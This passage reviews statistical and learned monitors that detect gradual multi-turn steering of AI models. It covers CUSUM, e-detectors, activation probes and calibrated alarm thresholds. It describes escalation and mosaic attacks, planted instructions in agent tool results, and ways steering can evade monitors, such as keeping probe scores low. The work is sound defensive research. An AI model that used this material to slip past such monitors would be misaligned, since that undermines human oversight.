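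Until recently, most of the general results for Pollak's criterion applied only as the average run length tended to infinity. Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, solved the problem for every finite run length. The method fixes a maximum delay, finds the longest run length that any rule can achieve within it, and then looks for the smallest delay that supports the required run length. Rules as close to optimal as desired use the statistic

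$$M_t = \omega_t + \Lambda_t M_{t-1},$$

where both the added amount ω and the alarm threshold can vary from turn to turn. Keeping them constant gives the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. In one model with yes-or-no observations, Tajer proves that the best rule is strictly faster than any Shiryaev-Roberts rule with a constant threshold, even one with an optimised starting value. A monitor for conversations could therefore gain something from a threshold that changes with the turn number, although the result assumes independent scores and known densities.

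### Probe quality governs the delay

Wang and Xie's *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the first of two arguments about what determines the delay. CUSUM starts a new cycle each time it returns to zero, and it raises an alarm when it reaches the threshold *h*. In a harmless conversation, the likelihood ratio has an expected value of one, so the probability that a cycle ends with a ratio of at least *e^h* is at most *e^−h*. A false alarm therefore takes at least *e^h* cycles on average. Each cycle lasts at least one turn, so the average run length before a false alarm grows exponentially with *h*.

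The delay grows only in proportion to it. After the change, the sum rises by *D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀) per turn on average, so it needs roughly *h*/*D* turns to reach the threshold. Setting *h* to the logarithm of the desired average run length γ gives the rule

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)}.$$

Xie and colleagues cite a proof by Lai that no method can improve on this ratio in the limit of very rare false alarms. The delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, so making false alarms rarer adds little delay. Doubling the average run length adds log 2/*D*, or about 1.4 turns in the worked example.

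The rule is too rough for short conversations. An approximation by Siegmund, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses for industrial quality control, is more precise. If each step of the sum has mean Δ and standard deviation 1, the average number of turns to an alarm is about

$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

The constant 1.166 allows for the sum overshooting zero and the threshold. In the example, Δ is −0.5 for harmless turns and 0.5 for drifting ones. With *h* = 5, the formula gives

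$$\frac{e^{6.166} - 6.166 - 1}{0.5} \approx 938 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{-6.166} + 6.166 - 1}{0.5} \approx 10.3.$$

This monitor would average about 938 harmless turns between false alarms and take about ten drifting turns to detect the drift, compared with the simple rule's estimate of 13.7. At this threshold, the bound *e^h* guarantees an average of only 148 harmless turns between false alarms, so it is very conservative here.

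A better probe moves the two distributions further apart. For normal scores with standard deviation 1 and means separated by *d*, the divergence is *d*²/2, so doubling the separation gives four times as much evidence per turn. Every monitor in the table below has an average run length of 938. The times include the first drifting turn, and the AUROC measures how well the scores separate single drifting turns from single harmless ones.

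| Separation | AUROC | Divergence | Turns to alarm, CUSUM | Turns to alarm, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.125 | 31 | 197 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 52 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2 | 3.3 | 7.0 |

CUSUM is faster in every row, and its advantage is greatest when the probe is weak. A monitor with a weak probe is useless without accumulation, though it is still slow with it. But a fixed threshold on the probe with a separation of 2 is faster than CUSUM on the probe with a separation of 1, so supporters of the fixed threshold are right to put so much effort into the probe.

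The averages matter less than the chance of an alarm before the conversation ends. The scenarios in the HarmAmp benchmark have about four steps. If all four give drifting scores and the sum starts at zero, CUSUM has at most a 12% chance of raising an alarm within the four turns at a separation of 1 and *h* = 5. At a separation of 2 and the same average run length, the chance is at least 75%.

The detection delay depends on how well the probe separates harmless turns from turns that are drifting but not yet harmful. Published AUROCs usually measure how well a probe separates harmless requests from openly harmful ones, which is an easier task, so a delay estimated from them may be much too short.

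Scoring every token would give many more observations, but these would overlap even more than scores from successive turns do. Dependence between scores can also cause false alarms. If the subject of a harmless conversation keeps every score near 0.8, the sum in the worked example rises by 0.3 a turn and reaches 3 on the tenth turn.

### When the drift is gradual

CUSUM assumes that the scores switch from one distribution to another all at once, but gradual steering may raise them a little at a time. Suppose that the mean score rises by 0.1 a turn from some turn onwards, and that the monitor is the one in the worked example, with *h* = 5. On average, the sum does not start to grow until the sixth turn of the rise, when the mean score first exceeds 0.5. If we ignore random variation, the sum is zero after five turns, 1.5 after ten and 5.5 after fifteen, which triggers the alarm. A sudden jump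 to a mean of 1 would trigger it after ten turns.

Most of this extra delay comes from the lack of early evidence and would affect any detector. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, describe a changing drift by a growth function *g*(*n*), the total evidence expected from the first *n* observations after the change. For a sudden jump, it is a straight line with slope *D*. For the ramp, it is

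$$g(n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{(0.1\,j)^2}{2} = \frac{0.01\,n(n+1)(2n+1)}{12}.$$

The first five turns supply only 0.275 of the 5 units needed. Even a detector tuned to the exact slope would need 14 turns to accumulate 5 units, one fewer than CUSUM by this rough calculation. CUSUM loses little on a steady ramp because the later scores are high enough to make up for the early ones. A fixed threshold with the same average run length would raise an alarm by the fifteenth turn only about a quarter of the time.

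CUSUM performs much worse if the drift levels off at a low value. If the mean score stays at 0.25, each turn subtracts 0.25 from the sum on average, so an alarm requires a run of high scores by chance. By Siegmund's formula, this takes about 142 turns. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.25 would need about 82 turns at the same average run length, which is also far too long for most conversations. A user who can reach harm while keeping the scores this low will escape both monitors.

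The remedy is to design the monitor for the smallest drift worth catching. To detect a shift of size δ in the mean, the monitor should subtract δ/2 from each score (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). Subtracting more delays the detection of small shifts, while subtracting less delays the detection of large ones. Designing for too small a shift usually adds less delay than designing for too large a one. A monitor designed for a shift of 1 takes 3.9 turns to detect a shift of 2, compared with 3.3 for a monitor designed for 2, but it takes 38 turns to detect a shift of 0.5, compared with 31 for a monitor designed for 0.5.

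*Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) contains a simulation of this strategy. A parameter of the data stayed at 1 for 500 observations, then varied between 2.79 and 11.12. A CUSUM designed for a change to 2 rose steadily after the change, even though the parameter kept moving. This is encouraging for steering that comes in bursts, but the simulated change lasted 1,500 observations, far longer than a conversation, and the parameter never fell below 2 in that time.

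If the likely shape of the drift is known, a monitor can compare each score with the value expected at that point in the drift, as Liang and colleagues do. The expected value depends on when the drift began, so the monitor has to keep a separate sum for every possible starting turn and cannot use CUSUM's simple recursion. To save computation, their method considers only starting points within a recent window. A conversation of 20 turns has 20 possible starts, so a monitor could track them all. It would be harder to find out whether steering has a usual shape, and what that shape is.

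### Evidence as winnings from a bet

Everything so far assumes that *f*₀ and *f*₁ are known. A developer can estimate the distribution of harmless scores from ordinary traffic, but drifting conversations are rare and vary widely. Newer statistical methods based on betting need much weaker assumptions. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. Before each score arrives, the bettor stakes all the money and chooses what each possible score would pay. The payoff can never be negative and, if the claim is true, must average no more than the stake. No strategy can then be expected to make a profit if the claim is true, so a large fortune is evidence against it.

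Suppose that a probe outputs numbers between 0 and 1 and that in a harmless conversation the next score averages at most 0.2, whatever has happened so far. A suitable bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by

$$L_t = 1 + 2\,(x_t - 0.2).$$

Scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give factors of 0.8, 1.2, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. The bettor's wealth starts at 1 and becomes 0.8, 0.96, 1.7, 3.5, 7.6 and 18.2. This wealth is an e-process, a measure of evidence that is never negative. If nothing is wrong, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, which is any rule for stopping that uses only what has happened so far.

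Ville's inequality turns wealth into an alarm. If nothing is wrong, the probability that an e-process *E* ever reaches 1/α is at most α:

$$P\big(\text{there is a } t \text{ with } E_t \ge 1/\alpha\big) \le \alpha.$$

This is because a bettor who stops on first reaching 1/α still has an average wealth of at most one, and so can reach 1/α in at most a fraction α of cases. For a per-conversation false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm should come at a wealth of 20, which the bettor in the example has nearly reached. The guarantee holds for conversations of any length, with no correction for checking after every turn.

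The size of the bet affects how fast wealth grows, but not the guarantee. If *f*₀ and *f*₁ are known, using the likelihood ratio *f*₁/*f*₀ as the payoff maximizes the average growth of log wealth, which is then *D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀) per turn. Wealth therefore grows slowly when the probe is weak, just as the CUSUM statistic does.

### Alarms when the distributions are unknown

A bettor who starts at the first turn may lose most of the money during a long harmless opening and then has to win it back, which is the same problem that CUSUM's reset solves. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve it by starting a new bet with one fresh unit at every turn. Adding up the wealth of all these bets gives a version of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, and taking the largest gives a version of CUSUM:

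$$M_t^{\mathrm{SR}} = L_t\,\big(M_{t-1}^{\mathrm{SR}} + 1\big), \qquad M_t^{\mathrm{CU}} = L_t\,\max\big(M_{t-1}^{\mathrm{CU}},\,1\big).$$

With the six scores above, the sum goes from 0.8 to 2.2, 5.7, 13.4, 31.6 and 78.3.

Both are e-detectors, which means that if nothing has changed,

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every stopping time τ. The total stake after τ turns is τ units, and fair bets cannot be expected to return more than that. Now let *N* be the time at which *M* first reaches a threshold *A*. Since *M* is then at least *A*,

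$$A \le \mathbb{E}[M_N] \le \mathbb{E}[N],$$

so the average run length is at least *A*. The proof doesn't require independent scores or a known distribution. It needs only each bet to be fair given everything that came before, although even this is a strong demand on real dialogue, where one high score often leads to another.

The same argument shows that the probability of a false alarm within the first *m* turns of a single conversation is at most *m*/*A*. For conversations of up to 20 turns, a threshold of *A* = 2,000 keeps the per-conversation false-alarm rate at or below 1%.

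A guarantee with such weak assumptions costs some speed. In the earlier worked example, the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic had reached 93 by turn 8. A guaranteed average run length of 119 needs a threshold of 119, so there would be no alarm yet, while CUSUM with a threshold calculated from the known distributions had already raised one. One more score of 1 would take the statistic to 156. For independent scores after the change, Shin and colleagues prove that the average delay is at most

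$$\frac{\log A}{\mathbb{E}[\log L]} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\log L]}{\mathbb{E}[\log L]^2} + 1.$$

With the example's normal distributions and *A* = 938, this is 18.7 turns, compared with 10.3 for a calibrated CUSUM. The 18.7 is an upper limit, so the real difference is smaller. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum over the maximum when little is known about the scores before the change, because at the same threshold the sum never raises an alarm later than the maximum does.

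If the size of the drift is unknown, the bettor can divide the money between several strategies, since an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. With four equal shares, the best strategy has to earn at most four times as much to trigger the alarm. This adds at most log 4, or about 1.4, to the evidence needed, which takes about three more turns to gather at a divergence of 0.5.

Shin and colleagues tested their method on eight seasons of basketball scores from the Cleveland Cavaliers. They assumed only that the point difference in any game was at most 80 and that the Cavaliers' average point difference before the change was no better than −1. With a threshold of 1,000, the method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after its star LeBron James had returned. The example shows that the method needs few assumptions, but each season has far more games than most conversations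 have turns.

An e-detector of this kind still needs a description of normal behaviour, such as the ceiling of 0.2 on the average harmless score. A single ceiling may not suit every user, because a nurse asking about overdoses might have high scores from the first turn without any drift. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, present a detector that doesn't need such a description. It measures the evidence against each distribution that the scores might have followed all along, and raises an alarm only when the evidence against every one of them is strong. It could therefore detect a change from the nurse's own usual level, in either direction.

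In a simulation with 500 normal observations before the change and a threshold of 1,000, the detector took an average of 17.3 observations to notice a shift of one standard deviation. The rule log *A*/*D* gives 13.8, and an earlier method needed 28.5. For a shift of two standard deviations, the average delay was 5.2. Not knowing either distribution thus added only a few observations to the delay, but the detector had 500 normal observations to learn from.

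Conversations do not provide such a long harmless opening, and Saha and Ramdas prove that this sets a limit on any detector that starts without knowing what is normal. If its probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, whatever the unchanging distribution, and the change comes after *T* observations, the probability that it ever raises an alarm is at most

$$\frac{T\,D(f_0\,\|\,f_1) + \log 2}{\log(1/\alpha)}.$$

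For normally distributed scores with a separation of 1, four harmless turns and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of detecting the drift is at most about 58%, even if the drift continues forever. With two harmless turns, the limit is 37%. So few harmless turns can't rule out that the drifting scores are typical for this user. A monitor can avoid this limit by learning what is typical from other people's conversations, but it can then no longer judge the nurse against the nurse's own earlier turns.

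## The view that a detector should learn the path of a conversation

Nobody has a reliable description of how scores behave in conversations, before or after drift begins. Supporters of learned detectors would work without one, by collecting conversations in which someone has marked where the harm begins and training a classifier to recognise how activations change as the conversation approaches that point.

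Statistical theory gives this view some support. Li, Fearnhead and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Change-Point Detection in Time Series via Deep Learning*, proved that a small neural network can exactly reproduce the CUSUM test for a shift in the mean of a sequence. With enough labelled examples, a trained network should do no worse than CUSUM. In simulations it did much better when successive observations depended on each other, as the turns of a conversation do. The theory requires the number of examples to be much larger than *n*² log *n* for a sequence of *n* observations, a value of about 1,200 for 20 turns, but far fewer were enough in practice. These results apply to complete sequences, not to alarms raised while the data are still arriving.

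### Five measures of movement

Kulkarni's method, Latent Adversarial Detection, is based on the idea that an attacker has to build trust, then change direction, then escalate. Each phase should move the model's activation to a new region, so an attack should trace a longer and more irregular path than an ordinary conversation.

At each user turn *t*, the model processes the whole conversation so far, and the monitor records the activation *v*ₜ at the last token of one chosen layer. The step since the previous user turn is Δₜ = *v*ₜ − *v*ₜ₋₁. From these the monitor computes five numbers:

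- the length of the latest step, ‖Δₜ‖
- the cosine similarity of *v*ₜ and *v*ₜ₋₁, which is 1 when they point the same way
- the length of the whole path, *C*ₜ = ‖Δ₂‖ + … + ‖Δₜ‖
- the change in step length, ‖Δₜ‖ − ‖Δₜ₋₁‖
- the average step length, *C*ₜ/(*t* − 1)

The values below are for an invented conversation whose activations have only two numbers each. On the first turn, the method sets the similarity to 1 and the other values to zero.

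| Turn | Activation | Step | Similarity | Path length | Change in step | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 4) | 5 | 0.71 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 5 | 0.71 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 11 | −4 | 3.7 |

On turn 3 the activation is back where it started, but the path length has doubled, because it can never fall.

The classifier receives these five numbers and the activation, for a total of 5,381 inputs for Gemma 3 27B. It uses boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. It outputs an estimated probability that the turn is adversarial, and the monitor raises an alarm on the first turn where this probability exceeds 0.5.

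To train the classifier, Kulkarni had a language model write conversations and label each message as harmless, pivoting or adversarial. A pivoting message moves towards the harmful goal but would pass as legitimate on its own. In one example, a user with delivery delays asks about customs inspections, then about moving goods without full compliance checks, and finally about falsifying shipping manifests. The harmless conversations deliberately cover the same subjects as the attacks, such as the security of power grids. When three other models labelled 50 of the conversations, their labels agreed least with the originals on pivoting messages, so the exact time of a change is partly a matter of opinion even in data written to contain one.

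A probe using only the current activation caught 76.2% of attacks in held-out synthetic conversations. Adding the five movement features raised this to 93.8%, with false alarms in 3.5% of harmless conversations. The five features alone caught 89.6%, so the path contained most of the useful information in these data.

When attacks had an average of 1.9 pivoting messages, only 22–26% of alarms, depending on the model, came early enough to prevent the first adversarial turn. Kulkarni then generated 329 conversations with an average of 6.7 pivoting messages. The share of early alarms rose to 66–83%, and the mean lead time rose from at most 0.31 turns to between 1.25 and 1.64. A longer pivoting phase gives any detector more chances to raise an alarm in time, so even a poor detector would improve somewhat. The measure also counts an alarm on a harmless opening message as early. The type of attack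 mattered too. On the original data, the probe for Llama 3.1 70B caught 44% of gradual escalations early but only 15% of attempts to misuse tools, where each request looks much like ordinary work.

### Dependence on the training data

The synthetic results did not hold for real conversations. A probe trained only on synthetic data flagged 99.1% of harmless conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kulkarni then added 1,200 LMSYS conversations to the training set and 300 from SafeDialBench, a benchmark of multi-turn attacks. On a test set drawn from all three sources, the best probe, for Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 89.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of harmless conversations. A classifier trained on word frequencies caught 95.1% but flagged 58.6%, so the activations provided information that word counts did not.

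Results differ widely between sources, which the combined figures don't show. The table gives ranges across four models, first with all three sources in the training data and then with the tested source left out.

| Test source | Attacks caught | Harmless flagged | Attacks caught, source left out | Harmless flagged, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 89–96% | 0.5–2% | 18–55% | 12–48% |
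| LMSYS | 52–58% | 5–7% | 100% | 100% |
| SafeDialBench | 99.5–100% | – | 0% | – |

The SafeDialBench result is weak evidence that the probes learned a general signature of steering. That source contains only attacks, so a probe can catch them all by learning to recognise the source's style. This would explain the jump in detection from zero to nearly 100% after 300 training examples at least as well. LMSYS contains both attacks and harmless conversations, and there the probes missed over 40% of the attacks. The LMSYS labels come from an automatic moderation filter applied to single messages, which is likely to miss steering that looks acceptable at every step.

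The false-alarm rates are not quite consistent either. The Qwen probe flagged 5.4% of the 634 harmless LMSYS conversations and 2.0% of the harmless synthetic ones. Even if all 797 synthetic test conversations had been harmless, the combined rate would be 3.5%, not 2.4%. The figures may come from different versions of the probe, and the 2.4% figure needs some caution.

Long conversations are especially hard for methods that measure path length. In LMSYS conversations with more than 20 turns, detection fell to 31–42%, probably because long harmless conversations also have long paths. An untrained alarm based on path length alone caught at least 99% of attacks but flagged 29–62% of harmless conversations. Conversation length can also inflate a detector's results. The near-perfect scores in *PsychoPass* came largely from including the number of turns as a feature. Kulkarni removed the turn number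 from the final probes, but it can still be recovered, because dividing the path length by the average step gives *t* − 1.

Labels for individual turns mattered a great deal. When Kulkarni gave each conversation a single label instead, the probes caught every synthetic attack but flagged 50–59% of harmless conversations, compared with 0.5–2% with turn labels. This is probably because a single label marks the harmless opening of every attack as harmful. Kulkarni concludes that the three-phase labels are essential, but the comparison changes both the number of categories and whether each turn gets its own label. Labelling each turn as either harmless or harmful might work nearly as well, but Kulkarni did not test this.

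The probes also do not transfer between models. Classifiers trained on one model's five movement features and tested on another's averaged an F1 score of about 50%, where F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Each model therefore needs its own labelled activations. Once these are stored, retraining takes less than 30 seconds on an ordinary processor.

To test evasion, Kulkarni simulated an attacker by shifting the activation of each adversarial turn back towards the previous one. Detection fell below half only when the shift removed 80–90% of the distance between the two. But real attackers cannot edit activations, and Kulkarni did not test messages written to keep the path short.

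### A sum that cancels

Das and Fioretto's NeuroFilter, first released in January 2026 and revised since, uses the direction of movement as well as its size. In its main privacy test, an assistant with access to a patient's records talks to an insurance agent, who is allowed to ask about the latest hospital visit but not the rest of the patient's history.

If *a*ₜ is the activation after turn *t*, its activation velocity is the change *a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁. Das and Fioretto train a linear probe to separate the velocities of attacks from those of harmless conversations. This gives a fixed vector of weights *w*. The monitor adds up the movement along *w*, which they call cumulative drift, and stops the conversation when the total exceeds a threshold τ:

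$$D_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} (a_k - a_{k-1})\cdot w.$$

This looks like evidence building up over turns, but almost everything in the sum cancels. For three turns,

$$D_3 = (a_1 - a_0)\cdot w + (a_2 - a_1)\cdot w + (a_3 - a_2)\cdot w = (a_3 - a_0)\cdot w.$$

The activations *a*₁ and *a*₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same happens at any length, so

$$D_t = (a_t - a_0)\cdot w.$$

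Das and Fioretto themselves note that the statistic measures total displacement and does not retain the full path. In fact it retains none of the path between its two ends. If every conversation begins from the same activation *a*₀, then *a*₀·*w* is a constant, and the alarm condition *D*ₜ > τ becomes

$$a_t\cdot w > \tau + a_0\cdot w.$$

This is a linear probe on the current activation with a fixed threshold. If *a*₀ varies, perhaps because each assistant starts with a different patient's record, subtracting it corrects for that conversation's starting point, which may be useful but still doesn't accumulate evidence across turns.

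With *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the activations in the invented conversation above project to 0.6, 5.6, 0.6 and 1.2. Measured from the first turn, the displacement is 0, 5, 0 and 0.6, while the path length is 0, 5, 10 and 11. If the conversation had stayed at (4, 4) from turn 2 onwards, the displacement would have remained at 5, whereas a CUSUM that subtracts 3 from each projection would have gained 2.6 every turn.

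If a weak signal persists and each turn adds independent noise, summing the scores makes the signal stand out more over time. A displacement contains noise from only its first and last activations, so its tenth value is no more reliable than its second. NeuroFilter can detect steering that has moved the activation far enough, but it cannot combine several small signs that are each too weak to trigger an alarm.

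Training on velocities could still produce a better *w* than training on activations. Das and Fioretto compared their velocity-trained probe with one trained on displacements from the start of the conversation. The velocity probe had one false positive on the original benchmark and caught every attack by Crescendo, an automated method of gradual escalation. The displacement probe made no errors on the original benchmark but missed two Crescendo attacks. Das and Fioretto call these findings preliminary, and the difference is too small to show whether training on velocities is better.

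On the insurance benchmark, NeuroFilter flagged every attack within three turns for all three models tested, while Llama Guard 4, a general text filter, missed 65% of attacks. But the benchmark has only 80 conversations, half of them for testing. If 20 of the test conversations were attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14% even though NeuroFilter caught them all. The reported false-positive rate of 0.05% cannot come from 40 conversations, because a single false alarm would make the rate at least 2.5%. The figure may be a fraction printed as a percentage, in which case the rate is 5%.

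Das and Fioretto also ran live attackers against the protected assistants. With thresholds chosen by cross-validation on the original attacks, the probes took up to seven turns to detect all the attacks. With a threshold of zero, they flagged every attack by Crescendo and by another automated attacker, GOAT, within five turns, but raised slightly more false alarms. In a harder test, Das and Fioretto used mosaic attacks, which split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions whose answers the attacker can combine. The probes' accuracy exceeded 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%.

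Each privacy rule seems to need its own probe. The direction learned for insurance was almost at right angles to the one learned for an interview-scheduling assistant. A probe trained on general harmfulness never exceeded 65% accuracy on single insurance requests. Moving a probe to a fine-tuned version of the same model also lowered its accuracy in most layers.

NeuroFilter needs very little computation. For a model with 5,120 numbers per activation, it computes one dot product per turn, which takes 10,240 arithmetic operations and adds 0.063 milliseconds, compared with 379 milliseconds for Llama Guard. When it intervenes, NeuroFilter is slightly slower than Llama Guard, at 632 milliseconds against 549, because the protected model must process the message before the probe can run.

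### A memory updated at every token

A recurrent network can keep information from the path that a displacement loses. Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, reduces the activation at every token to 64 features and keeps a memory *h* of 128 numbers. For each number in the memory, it computes a candidate value *h̃* and a gate *z* between 0 and 1, and updates

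$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t.$$

The gate sets how much of the old value the candidate replaces, from none at zero to all at one. If the memory holds 0.8 and the candidate is 0, a gate of 0.05 leaves 0.76, while a gate of 0.9 leaves 0.08. Training determines which tokens open the gate, so the network can learn to keep a suspicious request in memory through a long stretch of routine output. The memory is still a weighted average, so if every token gives the same modest candidate value, the memory approaches that value and stays there, whereas CUSUM would keep rising.

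The table compares the probe with a memoryless probe and with a text monitor, which is the language model Kimi K3 prompted with the same policy. The researchers set all thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. A chunk is one request, action or explanation within a session.

| | Iris Cyber Probe | Probe without memory | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
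| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.9% |

Memory helps much more with finding the harmful parts of a session than with deciding whether a session contains harm. One high score is enough to flag a session, and a probe without memory usually produces at least one in a harmful session. Part of the recurrent probe's advantage on chunks comes from flagging more chunks overall, whether harmful or not, but it also did better at equal false-positive rates.

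The probe mostly catches harm as it begins. Among 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alert came before the first harmful chunk in 10%, within it in 56% and after it in 28%. The other 6% had no alert. The training labels encourage this pattern because they mark a chunk as harmful only if it is harmful itself. When the researchers checked chunks from harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but that were labeled harmless, many seemed to contain harm, so some early alerts may be correct detections of harm that the labels missed.

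A probe needs a lot of data to learn to use a memory. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the recurrent probe did about as well as the one without memory. Its advantage in locating harm grew with more data and was still growing at about a million chunks, which came from more than 52,000 conversations. Kulkarni's largest training set had 2,625 conversations.

More training data from a single source is a poor substitute for data from varied sources. The researchers trained one version of the probe only on sessions from their automated attacker. On sessions from real use and outside vendors, its partial AUROC was 0.698 (measured over false-positive rates up to 10% and rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5). A version trained on a similar number of chunks from all the sources reached 0.836 on those sessions and scored only 0.007 lower than the first version on the automated attacks.

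Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) provides independent evidence that memory helps. It compares three kinds of detector built on the same activations. One scores each token alone, another uses moving averages of different lengths, and the last uses a recurrent network. The two with memory detected harmful replies better than the one without. They added less than 2.4% to the running time of a 122-billion-parameter model, compared with less than 1.3% for the detector without memory. The recurrent detector summarises the prompt in one step and then updates its memory through the reply, so its results are mainly evidence about harm that develops within a reply. *Kelp* (2025) had already used a similar recurrent design, with an overhead below 1.9%.

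### Adding a guarantee afterwards

None of these detectors has a stated limit on its errors. Kulkarni's alarm level of 0.5 is a default that does not correspond to any particular false-alarm rate per conversation. Das and Fioretto choose theirs by cross-validation or set it to zero. Reflection AI calibrates on whole harmless sessions, but at the threshold meant to flag 5% of them, its probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, 6.9% of sessions from real use and about 19% of a small set from the security company Gray Swan.

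Li and colleagues point out that a classifier learns to reduce the total number of errors, not to control false alarms and missed changes separately. Developers can give one kind of error more weight during training, but this only shifts the balance between them and doesn't set a limit on either. Learned detectors also lack formulas like CUSUM's that relate a threshold to the average run length and the expected delay, so a developer has to measure both on labelled conversations.

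It is possible to add a guarantee after training. Conformal calibration on harmless conversations works for any score, including a learned one, and limits the false-alarm rate. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, apply the same idea to missed attacks. (Their method is unrelated to the industrial monitor with nearly the same name.) They take *n* attack conversations in which the first unsafe reply is marked, and look for the least cautious threshold that stops enough of them before the user sees that reply. To guarantee that the monitor stops a new attack in time with probability at least γ, the number stopped must satisfy

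$$\text{attacks stopped in time} \ge (n+1)\,\gamma.$$

With 19 calibration attacks and a target of 90%, the threshold must be set so that the monitor stops 18 of them. As with false alarms, 19 are too few for a target of 99%, so the monitor would have to stop every conversation at the start. The new attack must again be exchangeable with the calibration attacks.

This does not show how many harmless conversations the monitor will stop. Zhang and colleagues tested scores computed from text instead of activations, in conversations with models instructed to be unusually compliant. With thresholds that stopped 5% of harmless conversations, the selected versions missed 3.4% and 12.5% of attacks in two simulated datasets, but 47.2% of attacks written by human testers. A developer can calibrate one threshold to limit missed attacks and another to limit false alarms, but a single threshold can do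 both only if the score separates attacks from harmless conversations well enough.

New kinds of attack can also break the guarantee. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the guaranteed detection rate held in most cases but not all. A learned detector could do much worse. For example, Kulkarni's probes detected none of the SafeDialBench attacks when those attacks were left out of training.

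## The view that a good probe score is not yet an alarm

Sceptics accept that activations carry signals related to harm, but they doubt that a high AUROC shows how well a monitor will work once it has to raise alarms. They also ask why anyone needs activations when the text of the conversation is available.

### Why good ranking can make a bad alarm

AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, but a monitor uses only one, and it has to be high enough that few harmless conversations cross it. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful conversations are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their means are 2 apart. The AUROC is then 0.92. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless conversations catches 64% of harmful ones, but one that flags 1% catches only 37%, and one that flags 0.1% catches 14%.

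A probe with the same AUROC can be a much worse alarm. Suppose instead that 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case, perhaps because they come from security professionals doing legitimate work, and the other 92% score below every harmful case. The AUROC is again 0.92, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless cases is above all the harmful scores, so it misses every harmful case.

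In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud checked how far real monitors have this problem. The paper separates three claims about a probe, each needing more evidence than the one before:

- *Representation accessibility* means that the probe ranks new cases well.
- *Restricted predictive value* means that activations improve on a competitive monitor that has only the text available at the same moment.
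- *Alarm-policy validity* means that a threshold fixed in advance catches enough harmful cases and keeps false alarms within a set limit on new data.

Even the strongest of these claims leaves open whether acting on the alarm would do any good.

Gao tested monitors in four settings. One uses the high-stakes inputs that McKenzie and colleagues collected. In another, the monitor predicts, before a small Llama model begins to reply, whether it will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, an AI agent reads a tool result that contains a planted instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task. None of these settings tests the gradual steering of a conversation, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

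Gao used separate harmless cases to choose thresholds for each monitor that should keep the false-alarm rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. In the refusal setting, a "harmful" case is a request that the model refuses.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Harmless flagged, 5% limit | Harmful caught, 5% limit | Harmless flagged, 10% limit | Harmful caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, text and activations | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
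| Refusals, text and activations | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, last-token activation | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

No monitor met the standard Gao had set in advance, which was to catch 80% of harmful cases at both limits. Gao concludes that the monitors for high-stakes inputs and refusals have restricted predictive value, and that those for the two agent benchmarks show only representation accessibility. The 80% standard is a choice, however, and a monitor that only triggers a second check could be useful even if it caught far fewer cases.

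The AgentDojo monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% false-alarm limit. The AUROC compares single attempts by the agent, while the detection figures treat ten attempts at the same task as one case. A high score on any safe attempt counts as a false alarm for the whole case, which forces the threshold up. Grouping also had a large effect on a text-only monitor, which caught 36% of harmful cases at the same limit when each case had one attempt, but only 5% when each had ten.

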